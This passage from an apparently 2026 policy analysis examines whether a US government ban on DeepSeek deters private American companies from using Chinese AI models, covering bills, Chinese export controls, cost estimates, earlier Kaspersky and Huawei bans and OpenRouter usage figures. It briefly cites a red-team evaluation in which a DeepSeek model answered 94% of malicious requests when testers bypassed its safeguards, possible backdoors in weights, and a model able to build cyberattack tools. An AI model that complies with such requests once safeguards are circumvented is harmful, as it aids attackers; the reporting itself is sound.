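Some of the report's other evidence has little to do with the risk to companies that use the models. IANS describes a Chinese military tender from July that required a cyber training facility to integrate DeepSeek. This shows that the Chinese military wants the model, but not that DeepSeek helped, since the weights are public. The foreword also cites attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring American companies from using DeepSeek would not have prevented those attacks, because an attacker can download the weights.

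The report makes 12 nonbinding recommendations. Smalley lists the main ones, which would affect quite different groups.

The recommendation to bar Chinese models from federal contract work would go further than the DeepSeek order because it covers every Chinese developer, so the subcontractor that runs Qwen on a civilian project would have to replace it. The phrase "federal contract work" suggests that, as under the FASCSA clause, a contractor could keep using the models for its other business. GSA already asks about a model's origin in some contracts through its new AI clause, but the committees want Chinese models excluded.

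The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This could bind private companies that have never sold anything to the government, such as an electricity supplier or a bank. The federal government counts 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including food and information technology, so the restriction's reach would depend heavily on which functions count as sensitive. Controlling part of a power grid presumably would, but answering questions about a customer's electricity bill might not.

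A third proposal is an AI bill of materials, a record of the models behind a product and where they came from. Buyers could use it to find a DeepSeek or Qwen model under another name, which would solve one of the hardest problems in complying with the DHS order. The government could make the record compulsory for everyone, including ordinary software vendors, or ask for it only when buying software. In the second case, private companies could ignore it, though a vendor that had prepared the record for an agency could easily give it to other customers.

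Most of the remaining proposals are for the government itself, such as testing Chinese models systematically and setting a standard for establishing where models come from. The chairmen also want to penalise developers that illicitly distil American models, and to examine American firms' sales of labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. In a statement the same day, they urged President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

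If Congress or the administration adopted all of these proposals, Airbnb could probably continue using Qwen to summarise support cases, and DoorDash could keep most of its Chinese models. After investigating private companies for seven months, the committees did not recommend a general ban on private use, at least according to published accounts of their proposals.

### Bills and the new Congress

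The proposals in Congress also mostly concern government use. The No Adversarial AI Act, the June 2025 bill to keep AI models from China and other adversaries out of federal agencies, would allow exceptions for research and counterterrorism, Newsday reported. Its House sponsors were Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the select committee's top Democrat, according to MeriTalk. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommended the DeepSeek order, would identify the AI systems covered by the bill.

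That council can already recommend a FASCSA order against Alibaba or Moonshot, so DHS could extend its ban to other developers, one company at a time, without waiting for Congress. For a business trying to predict whether Qwen will be next, the council's actions matter at least as much as the bill.

Another bill targets developers. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed that the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Entity List. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft. Bessent was already threatening such sanctions by July, so the bill would do more to press the government to use its existing powers than to create new ones. It would affect American companies indirectly, if sanctions stopped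 them from paying for a model or its licence.

A third proposal would require a machine-readable record, similar to the chairmen's bill of materials, for Defense Department AI. It is an amendment from Representative Janelle Bynum, an Oregon Democrat, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June. The record would need enough detail for the department to judge quickly how a newly discovered vulnerability affected a system. The amendment would not directly require anything of a company that sells only to private customers.

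None of these three proposals appears to have become law. Supporters would have to reintroduce any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends. The annual defence act is the most likely route before then, because Congress nearly always passes one in December and used the one it passed in 2025 to restrict DeepSeek.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Garbarino and Moolenaar will then lose their chairs and will no longer decide what their committees investigate. The new majority will also decide whether to renew the select committee, which the House has to re-establish in each Congress. The chairmen published their recommendations 17 days after the election, which left them little time to get them passed before January.

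Limits on government use could survive the change fairly easily, because both parties have supported them. A bipartisan House report on DeepSeek had already suggested barring agencies and contractors from procuring Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. It is harder to predict what Democrats would do about private companies. They might favour disclosure or liability rules, but they could also worry about leaving smaller businesses dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic.

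Trump would still have to sign any bill, or Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The chairmen published their report just after he returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Good relations with Beijing would make sanctions less likely, whichever party controls Congress. They would have less effect on procurement rules, which his administration had already used against DeepSeek.

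### China's response and its own export controls

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the DeepSeek order on 20 October. The commerce ministry said the United States had ignored an understanding between the two countries' leaders, and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm to China's interests. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports no specific countermeasure from either ministry. When Reuters asked about the disclosure plan in November, the Chinese embassy also answered in general terms. Because the commerce ministry's promise covers only actions that cause substantive harm, Beijing has room to do nothing, especially as many federal agencies had blocked DeepSeek long before the order.

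China's own export rules could affect American users more. On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed new controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal could not have been a response to the publication of the DeepSeek order, which came three days later, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

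The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned group includes the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. That group probably doesn't include a general-purpose model such as Qwen. The restrictions are more relevant to US companies' use of Chinese models, because they cover deploying AI models abroad when those models contain restricted technology.

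AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt access through APIs, websites or apps, as well as technology that developers have already made public. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls would therefore not affect weights that American companies have already downloaded, but a developer might need a licence before publishing a new model.

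The words "simplified licensing" suggest that the ministry expects open releases to continue. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so the draft had not stopped new releases by then. The public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October, but the rest of the draft takes effect only when the government issues final rules.

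The most capable models may face tighter limits. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In October, the commerce ministry listed AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself among its concerns. American officials worry about the same ability. The House report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools. China could well require an export licence for such a model.

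The exemption for APIs would also push American companies towards the form of access that the US government trusts least. If China released fewer weights but kept its APIs open, the newest Chinese models would be available only as services that send data to China. A company that uses Qwen to summarise support cases could keep its existing copy for years, but one that wants every improvement in coding ability would have to send its code to China or find another supplier.

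## The argument that the ban will deter private companies

Private companies can still use DeepSeek, so the order can affect them only if they react to it. Five days after it became public, experts predicted such a reaction in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). The prediction was cautious, with only "may" deter in the headline. The summary beneath it mentions software firms, cloud providers and other businesses whose choice of models the ban might influence.

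Influencing a company's choice of model is a weaker effect than deterring it from using Chinese models. A software firm that replaced DeepSeek with Kimi, another Chinese model, would fit the summary but not the headline.

The argument below is a reconstruction from the order's terms and other commentators' writing. The experts in The Star may not accept every step.

1. Vendors that sell to civilian agencies must take DeepSeek out of what they sell them.
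2. Keeping a separate version for private customers costs more than dropping DeepSeek for everyone.
3. The order's vague wording makes companies avoid more than it forbids.
4. Customers, insurers and investors copy the government's standard.
5. Companies become wary of Qwen and Kimi as well, because they expect the government to restrict those next.

The ban could have some effect even if some of these are false. For example, a vendor might drop DeepSeek for every customer to protect its federal sales, even if no insurer asked about it. But unless companies also become wary of Qwen and Kimi, the argument implies a loss for DeepSeek, not for Chinese models in general.

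### Others who expect a chilling effect

On 15 October, before news of the order, Zhou (2026) suggested in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that procurement rules might lead some American companies to rely less on Chinese models. Zhou was referring to companies that serve federal agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries, a much smaller group than American business as a whole.

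Some Americans have discussed deterrence as a deliberate policy. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego suggested to Bloomberg that uncertainty about regulation might deter companies more than any particular measure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that agencies could create fear, uncertainty and doubt through guidance without banning anything. *GT investigates* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes both men and treats Ball's remarks as advice to the government. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* treats them as a prediction and identifies Ball as a strategist at OpenAI, which competes with the Chinese developers.

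Chinese state media have made a similar argument in criticizing the order. In *正听丨安全借口难掩美打压中国AI企业的真实意图* ("Security pretexts cannot hide America's real aim of suppressing Chinese AI companies"), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Hu (2026) predicted that the order would have a chilling effect and suggested that the US government might want one. The telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua told Zhang of Global Times that the United States was gradually raising the compliance costs and political risks of using Chinese models. He expected American agencies and contractors to pay considerably more for AI, but thought the order would barely slow the spread of Chinese models worldwide.

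These outlets have an interest in presenting American policy as hostile and self-defeating. Still, Ma's two predictions could both come true, because DeepSeek could lose customers in the United States and gain them elsewhere. His prediction about worldwide use is not evidence that American companies will ignore the order.

The paper's comparison of the ban to a rule on foreign robotics is weaker. Intel sought an exemption from that rule because replacing its machines would take years. Replacing an AI model is usually much quicker, as DoorDash's estimates showed.

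### Vendors with federal customers

Vendors that supply civilian agencies have the clearest reason to drop DeepSeek. Agencies must remove third-party products built on it, and vendors' contracts may forbid them to supply DeepSeek or use it in federal work. Hu said Washington could use access to the government market to press American companies to use DeepSeek less.

However, most companies that use DeepSeek probably have no federal customers. Lindy sells AI assistants to other businesses, and an app for restaurants or a small online shop may never deal with a government agency. Nobody has counted the vendors that both build on DeepSeek and sell to civilian agencies. There may not be many, because after the restrictions of 2025, a vendor that wanted federal work had good reasons to choose another model long before Mullin signed the order.

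A few vendors could still have a large effect, because each chooses a model for all its customers. Suppose a program for summarising documents has ten federal customers and 5,000 private ones. If the vendor removes DeepSeek from the whole product, all 5,010 stop using it, including many that didn't know the program relied on it, whereas removing it only from the government's version affects just the ten federal customers. The effect on private companies therefore depends heavily on whether vendors also remove DeepSeek from the version they sell to everyone else.

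### One version or two

A vendor with federal customers has to prepare and test a replacement for DeepSeek, whether it switches all its customers or only the federal ones. It can then compare the cost of maintaining two versions with the money DeepSeek saves it on private customers.

Let *D* be the extra yearly cost of running the replacement for every customer, *f* the federal share of the work and *M* the yearly cost of maintaining a second version. Dropping DeepSeek for everyone is cheaper when

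(1 − *f*) × *D* < *M*

A vendor might summarise 250,000 documents a day, like the company in the earlier cost example, and do a tenth of that work for the government. The second version might take half of one engineer's time, which would cost $120,000 a year. Replacing DeepSeek V4 Flash with a cheap American open model for all customers would cost about $94,000 more a year. Keeping DeepSeek for the private customers would save nine tenths of that, or roughly $85,000. That is less than the second version would cost, so the vendor would do better to drop DeepSeek altogether.

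If GPT-5.5 is the replacement, the vendor would save nearly $1.2 million a year by keeping DeepSeek for private customers, so it should keep both versions. But a vendor with a tenth of the workload would save only about $118,000, slightly less than the $120,000 it would spend on the engineer.

So the claim that two versions cost more is plausible for small vendors and for those with a cheap replacement. It becomes more plausible as American open models improve, because vendors then have less to gain from keeping DeepSeek. Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October, according to Zhou, and Amazon released Ergo in December.

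The best objection is that a second version may cost almost nothing. Many products already send different customers' requests to different models, and the vendor of such a product can exclude DeepSeek for federal accounts by changing a setting and checking that it works. *M* is then close to zero, and even a small saving justifies keeping DeepSeek.

The large cloud hosts Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all made DeepSeek's models available on their platforms by 2025, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek gains business traction despite security risks*. They run separate services for government customers, so they can leave DeepSeek out of those and offer it to everyone else. If the order does influence cloud providers, as the experts in The Star thought it might, the cost of keeping two versions is unlikely to be the reason.

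This part of the argument best fits a small software company with one online service, a few valuable federal contracts and no easy way to separate its federal customers from the rest.

### Vague wording and the price of caution

When a rule is unclear, company lawyers have a reason to prefer the broader reading. If they approve DeepSeek and turn out to be wrong, the company could lose a contract. If they forbid it unnecessarily, the company spends more on AI, but few people will count that as a legal mistake.

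The DeepSeek order leaves plenty of room for a broad reading because it does not define the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The word "implementations" favours a narrower reading, but an Associated Press report, reposted as *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), omitted that word and described products "developed using DeepSeek". A company that learned about the order from this report could easily conclude that its programmers had to stop using the model.

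Executives who remember the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may also confuse this order with harsher measures. In March, when the Pentagon was preparing to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, Axios explained that such a designation forces any company with government ties to separate from the supplier. The DeepSeek order still lets contractors use DeepSeek for their other business.

Companies in regulated industries have to worry about their regulators as well as government contracts. The Decoder quotes Ball's summary of the strategy: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." Officials have floated several ways to create that risk, including warning letters from financial regulators and intelligence agencies, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. A bank would probably take such a letter seriously even if it created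 no new legal duty, because the regulator oversees much more of the bank's business than its use of AI.

However, Chinese models are cheap. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article, reported that companies were already trying them in July because American models were getting more expensive. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, cites two American sources on DeepSeek's growth. DeepSeek's share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 9% in January to 18% in June. Ramp, which manages spending for more than 50,000 businesses, named DeepSeek one of its fastest-growing software vendors in June.

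DeepSeek grew quickly after Congress had restricted it in defence and many agencies had blocked its app. This suggests that, for many users, general official disapproval did not outweigh its low price. The growth is weaker evidence about companies' legal caution, because developers who choose models on OpenRouter may not consult a lawyer, and a vendor can be among the fastest-growing while it still has few customers.

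American critics of a ban also emphasise price. In July the Little Tech Association sent the White House a letter on behalf of 179 technology founders and companies, asking it to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones. They warned that broad restrictions would raise start-ups' costs and leave them dependent on a few large suppliers, and asked for safeguards against specific risks instead. The American Action Forum, a free-market policy institute, has also pointed to the savings from open models. The Atlantic Council, a research institute on international affairs, considers a categorical ban imprudent and short-sighted.

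These critics were arguing against a ban on private use, which the order does not impose. But if they are right about the savings, many companies will need a stronger reason than vague wording to stop using Chinese models. The letter is also a sign that some founders were still willing to defend Chinese models in public in July, when officials were already talking about pressure.

Whether a company puts price or caution first probably depends on how large its AI bill is compared with what it could lose. Polsia was saving more than $13 million a year with Chinese open models, and a start-up is unlikely to give that up over a rule that does not apply to it. A bank that used DeepSeek V4 Flash for the summarising work in the earlier example could replace it with a cheap American model for about $94,000 a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of a dispute with its regulator. Legal caution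 should therefore affect banks, insurers, hospitals and similar companies most, and have very little effect on start-ups for which AI is one of the largest expenses.

### Customers, insurers and investors

A company with no federal contracts, whose lawyer isn't worried about the ban, may still face pressure from customers. A large customer might ask its suppliers whether they use any product that the federal government has banned, since asking takes little effort. A supplier that says yes may have to explain why or lose the sale.

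Companies can react to DeepSeek without being ordered to. At the end of January 2025, "hundreds" of clients of the security firm Armis, particularly those associated with governments, were trying to block access to DeepSeek, according to an Armis executive quoted in Claims Journal's *DeepSeek’s AI Restricted by ‘Hundreds’ of Companies in Days* (2025). They were worried about leaks to the Chinese government and weak privacy protection.

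It is less clear that the companies were copying the government. Companies and agencies acted within the same few days, so they may just have had the same worry about the app. And if the companies most sensitive to Washington's views already blocked DeepSeek in 2025, the order has fewer of them left to influence. The order does add a formal federal decision that a customer can cite in a contract or a questionnaire.

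Hu pointed out in reply to DHS that self-hosting addresses the worry about leaks, so a customer who cares only about where the data go should have no objection to it.

But some worries concern the model itself. In one evaluation, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers tried to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). The result applies only to the versions tested. It would matter much more to a company that runs a public chatbot than to one whose staff use the model to summarise invoices.

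TechRepublic also describes a flaw in Transformers, a popular program for running models, that could let a malicious configuration file execute code on the user's machine. The danger is real, but an attacker could use such a file with a model from any country. Hu responded to the malware allegation by saying that developers around the world have established the safety of DeepSeek's models by downloading and testing them. Widespread testing makes an obvious fault less likely, but it can't rule out a backdoor.

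Another objection is that outsiders, including insurers, can't easily see which model a company runs. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that officials concede they cannot realistically block or remove models that companies have already downloaded and host themselves.

But an insurer can ask a company which models it uses without inspecting its servers, and a company that lies may lose its cover when it makes a claim. TechRepublic advises companies to keep an inventory of their models that records each one's origin, version and licence, where it runs and who is responsible for it. A company that follows this advice can answer the insurer accurately, and a customer's auditor or a court could also demand the inventory.

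The evidence about investors comes from a study, described by CUHK Business School, of more than 28,000 exchanges between Chinese listed companies and their investors from January 2022 to June 2025. Investors frequently asked whether a company used or planned to use particular AI models, and mentioned ChatGPT and DeepSeek far more than others. American shareholders could ask the same question, but they might hope the company avoids DeepSeek, and their asking would not necessarily change what it does. Investors in a small start-up may care more about how fast it is spending their money, which would favour DeepSeek.

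This premise is weakest for insurers, since none of the commentators discussed here names one that has refused cover or raised a premium because a company used a Chinese model. It fits suppliers to large corporations best, followed by listed companies and start-ups that hope to be bought by one. It hardly applies to a company that sells to individuals who don't ask which model the app uses.

### Qwen, Kimi and the cost of waiting

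Hu expected American companies to use less Chinese AI in their supply chains, fearing that Washington would impose similar limits on other Chinese developers. He cited Huawei, ZTE and Kaspersky as companies that had faced procurement restrictions before wider ones.

Two proposals in Congress, both described by Zhou, gave companies some reason to expect this before the order became public. On 1 October, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. Unlike the DHS order, the draft explicitly covers derived models that get a substantial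 part of their weights or training material from a banned model through fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

Congress had enacted neither by mid-October, and both concern government use. A defence contractor about to replace DeepSeek with Kimi therefore had more reason to check section 1651 first than a hotel chain did.

Even a company that expects wider restrictions may prefer to wait for them. If it can replace a model in a few weeks, it can keep saving money until a rule arrives. For the company in the earlier cost example, switching from DeepSeek to a cheap American model would cost about $130,000 in the first year, and switching from another Chinese model with the same price as V4 Flash would cost a similar amount. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance of a ban at the end of that year. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of paying $35,500 for engineering and testing, plus any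 losses from a rushed change. Waiting is cheaper on average unless those losses would exceed about $220,000.

How much notice companies are likely to get therefore matters a great deal. With six months' warning, even DoorDash could replace its most deeply embedded Chinese model in time. But a company that relies on a fine-tuned model and gets no warning could lose an important feature for months, which might well cost more than $220,000. So companies that have built a Chinese model deeply into a product have the most reason to replace it early, although doing so also costs them the most.

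A company starting a new project has to do the engineering whichever model it uses, so choosing an American one means only higher running costs and perhaps lower quality. Even a small risk of a future ban may be enough to make it choose the American model. If the order makes companies wary of Chinese models generally, the effect should appear in new projects before existing ones.

Some of that wariness may be a response to Beijing rather than Washington. China proposed its own export controls on AI three days before the order became public. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that the proposal had made users anxious that Beijing might cut off the models they depend on. She thought Beijing was not yet doing so but was making clear that it could. A simple count of companies leaving Chinese models would not distinguish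 those that feared DHS from those that avoided Qwen that autumn because they doubted there would be future versions.

Because the order names only DeepSeek, many American companies may instead conclude that other Chinese models, such as Kimi, are acceptable. Defence contractors and companies that follow federal policy closely seem most likely to expect further bans, while developers who switch models whenever a better one comes out seem least likely to.

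### Four responses that "deterred" can hide

Companies can react to the order in at least four ways that people might call deterrence, and these would affect the Chinese developers very differently.

| Response | Effect on use of DeepSeek | Effect on use of all Chinese models | Company most likely to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop Chinese models | Falls | Falls | Defence contractor or regulated company with a small AI bill |
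| Move from DeepSeek to another Chinese model | Falls | Stays about the same | Software vendor with some civilian agency customers, or a start-up that pays by the token |
| Keep the model but hide its origin | Stays the same, but may appear to fall | Stays the same, but may appear to fall | Vendor whose private customers dislike Chinese technology |
| Postpone new projects | Grows more slowly | Grows more slowly | Large company whose lawyers and managers must approve each new model |

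A company's response is clear evidence for the headline in The Star only if the company drops Chinese models altogether. It would then have to find a replacement, but it may lose very little if American open models are good enough for the work.

A company that switches from DeepSeek to another Chinese model complies with the DHS order and keeps most of its savings. The switch would hurt DeepSeek and help Moonshot or Alibaba. If Washington wants to reduce American dependence on Chinese AI, the switch achieves almost nothing, and a company that pays Moonshot for access to Kimi K3.1 Pro could send more money to China than before.

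A company can hide a model's origin without lying to anyone. It may give the model a new name, as Anysphere did with Composer 2 well before the order, or leave the model out of its marketing. It might also stop buying DeepSeek through OpenRouter and run the weights itself, in which case OpenRouter would record a fall even though the company used the model as much as before. DeepSeek made this option somewhat more attractive on 20 October, when it published DeepInfer, software that Hu says makes models faster and cheaper to run on a company's own machines. Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues told Gao and Huang that Washington wanted companies to feel they could not use Chinese models publicly. A company could respond to that pressure by hiding the model and continuing to use it.

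Hiding the use of a Chinese model is riskier for a vendor with federal customers, because its contract may require it to disclose the model. Hiding it would also become harder if Washington adopted a disclosure rule or a country-of-origin label for AI products. Tal Feldman, who once built AI models for the US government, proposed such a label in the New York Times in July.

**Postponing a project** leaves the least evidence. An insurance company might plan a November test of DeepSeek for sorting claims, then postpone it until its lawyers have read the order. The company never appeared in the usage figures, so the delay doesn't lower them. If the lawyers approve the test in February, DeepSeek will have lost three months of one customer's business because of the order. If the company buys an American model in the meantime, DeepSeek may have lost the customer for good.

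## Evidence from earlier bans and from the weeks since October 2026

Kaspersky and Huawei both lost federal business years before the government restricted what private customers could buy from them. The outcomes differed mainly because customers could leave Kaspersky at very little cost, while leaving Huawei was very expensive for small telephone companies.

### Kaspersky, 2017 to 2024

On 13 September 2017, DHS gave civilian agencies 30 days to find any software from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, and told them to start removing it within 90 days. The directive did not apply to private buyers, but the electronics chain Best Buy had stopped selling Kaspersky products a few days earlier, and Office Depot and Staples soon followed. Office Depot let customers exchange Kaspersky products for a McAfee product.

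By Kaspersky's own figures, its North American sales fell 8% in 2017 and another 25% in 2018, which left them about 31% below their 2016 level. Its worldwide revenue grew in both years, reaching $726 million in 2018, so the decline was specific to North America.

This is the best precedent for the experts' prediction about DeepSeek, but the directive was only one of several causes. The FBI had reportedly been privately advising companies to drop the software. In October 2017, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used it to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency worker. Congress wrote a government-wide ban into law that December. Since Best Buy acted before DHS, the allegations probably mattered at least as much as the purchasing rule. DHS has alleged less about DeepSeek's weights, saying only that they might contain malware.

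Antivirus software was also easy to replace, because customers typically renewed once a year and rival products cost about the same. Three retail chains could remove Kaspersky from many shelves without consulting its users. Cloud hosts are the nearest equivalent to those retailers for an open-weight model, but if a host drops the model, a company can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

In June 2024, the Commerce Department imposed a full ban, prohibiting Kaspersky from selling to anyone in the United States. The company had to stop new sales on 20 July and updates on 29 September. A business that dropped Kaspersky in 2017 because it expected a general ban was right to expect one, but it could have kept using the software for almost seven more years.

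Stopping the updates was enough to make the antivirus software nearly useless, because it needs constant information about new threats. A similar ban would work against DeepSeek's own API, but downloaded weights need no updates, so a company satisfied with what its copy can do would lose nothing.

### Huawei and ZTE, 2012 to 2024

In October 2012 the House intelligence committee advised American network operators to buy from companies other than Huawei and ZTE. The largest carriers had already mostly kept Huawei out of their networks. They had government customers and regularly needed approval for mergers and radio spectrum, so they had good reasons to avoid conflict with the federal government.

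Small rural carriers kept buying Huawei equipment after the warning because, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, it was affordable and it worked. A rural carrier also has few customers to share the cost of each tower, so a cheaper supplier makes a bigger difference to it than to AT&T. The warning did not change these incentives, and carriers could spend federal subsidies on Huawei equipment for several more years.

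Their incentives changed when the government put conditions on subsidies and funded replacements. After section 889 restricted federal purchasing, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred carriers from spending Universal Service Fund subsidies, which support rural telephone and internet service, on Huawei or ZTE equipment. That rule took effect for the two companies in mid-2020. Congress had created a programme in March 2020 to reimburse small carriers for replacing the equipment they already had.

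Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion. Many carriers could not afford to finish the work, and Congress did not supply the remaining $3 billion or so until December 2024, twelve years after the original warning. In November 2022, the FCC stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment for sale in the United States.

Like the rural carriers, start-ups that use DeepSeek chose a Chinese supplier for its price and have little federal business to protect. But most of them receive no federal subsidy that the government could threaten to withdraw. If the comparison holds, warnings and purchasing rules will change the behavior of companies that depend on the government and have little effect on the rest.

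The comparison is imperfect because an AI model is usually cheaper to replace and harder to find than a radio on a tower. A company worried about a ban can therefore switch at much lower cost than a rural carrier could, so some companies might drop a model out of caution alone, even if a warning about network equipment would not have persuaded them to replace it.

### Private use after the 2025 DeepSeek restrictions

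Device bans on DeepSeek began in January 2025, and some companies blocked the app within the same days as government agencies. Chinese models were little used for most of that year on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models. In the week that began on 24 November 2025, MiniMax's M2 was the only Chinese model among the nine most used, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight*.

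Use grew quickly in 2026. Vercel, an American web-hosting company, runs a similar service called AI Gateway for software already serving customers. Open-weight models rose from 11% of the gateway's tokens in April to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). DeepSeek alone had 22.6%, more than three quarters of the open-weight total. In July it became the second-largest developer on the gateway by volume, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

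Open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway also rose, from less than 4% in June to 14% in August, when they handled 56% of the tokens, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

Private use rose about a year after the device bans. The bans may have slowed adoption in 2025, or that year's Chinese models may not have been good enough to attract many developers. The timing favours the second explanation, because DeepSeek's use took off after it released V4 in April 2026, even though Congress had just tightened the restrictions in December 2025. If the bans did discourage developers, a better and cheaper model was enough to outweigh that effect.

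The 2025 bans are a weaker guide to how software vendors will react to the July 2026 order, because they mostly covered DeepSeek's app and website. Under the order, a vendor can lose a sale even if it runs the weights on an American server.

### OpenRouter before and after 19 October

OpenRouter publishes its rankings by week, and one of its weeks began on Monday 19 October, the day the order became public. Readers can therefore compare the weeks on either side of that date, although the figures cover customers worldwide.

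In the last week before the news, DeepSeek's four leading models processed 44.25 trillion of the platform's 164 trillion tokens, or 27%, according to *周Token消耗榜丨164万亿近期首次回落，DeepSeek宕机与上新同步上演*, an edition of DoNews' weekly Chinese column on token use. V4.1 Flash, a small, cheap model that DeepSeek had released in September and updated on 17 October, processed most of those tokens. The table combines the two versions of V4.1 Flash because users were moving from one to the other.

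| Week ending | All models, trillion tokens | V4.1 Flash, both versions | Share of platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | 172 | 41.0 | 24% |
| 18 October | 164 | 36.5 | 22% |
| 25 October (first week after the news) | 188 | 51.6 | 27% |
| 1 November | 194 | 63.0 | 32% |
| 8 November | 210 | 73.6 | 35% |
| 15 November | 211 | 74.7 | 35% |
| 22 November | 210 | 80.4 | 38% |
| 29 November | 252 | 113.5 | 45% |

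Use of DeepSeek's model on OpenRouter tripled in six weeks and its share of the platform doubled, while use of all other models combined grew by less than 10%. The updated version alone processed 100 trillion tokens in the last week of November, a record for any model on the platform, according to *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* ("DeepSeek breaks the record") (刘, 2026).

Sources differ on one of the totals. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十* gives 211 trillion tokens for the week to 15 November, while Yicai Global's report on the following week implies that the total was about 194 trillion. Using the lower total would raise DeepSeek's share that week to 39% but would not change the trend.

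Use of Chinese models as a group also grew. Those among the nine most-used models processed 79.18 trillion tokens in the week to 18 October, according to TMTPost, and 165.94 trillion in the week to 29 November (宋, 2026, *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*). Their share of all tokens on the platform rose from 48% to 66%. The number of tokens processed by the American models in the top nine fell from 17.36 trillion to 13.94 trillion.

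Whether the weekly figures suggest a deterrent effect depends on which week is chosen. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for Third Straight* reports that in the first week after the news, the total for American models in the top nine grew by 29% and the total for Chinese models by 18%. In the week of the House report, the Chinese total fell by 6.7% and the American total rose by almost 30%. A week later, the Chinese total rose by 49% and the American total fell by 27%. These totals include only models in the top nine, so they can change sharply when one model enters or leaves the list.

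A fall in American use could easily go unnoticed in the worldwide growth. Suppose American companies sent 30% of V4.1 Flash's traffic in the week before the news, or about 11 trillion tokens. If they then cut their use by half, DeepSeek would have lost 5.5 trillion tokens a week, while its total grew by 77 trillion. The table rules out a collapse in DeepSeek's use on OpenRouter, but not a substantial drop in use by American companies.

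Token counts can also overstate how much people depend on a model. About 90% of V4.1 Flash's volume in September came from cache reads, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. In a cache read, a program resends text that the model has already processed, such as the earlier steps of a long task, at a much lower price, which for this model was about 0.6 cents per million tokens. If the updated version had the same pattern, 90 trillion of its tokens in late November were cache reads, which cost its users a total of about $540,000. A few heavy users could account for much of that spending.

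Some programs use enough tokens to affect the rankings by themselves. One AI agent, Hermes, used 11.6 trillion tokens in the week to 11 October, about 7% of the platform's total (张, 2026, *周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四，DeepSeek一个模*). If its makers changed its default model, DeepSeek's share could move by several percentage points without most companies changing their view of the order.

### Other platforms, cloud catalogues and company announcements

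On 19 October itself, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that open-weight models had passed 70% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway for the first time. That share must describe use before the news, so it is a useful baseline, but the sources discussed here do not give a later figure to compare it with. A later figure would also need to be broken down by developer, because the share includes American open-weight models.

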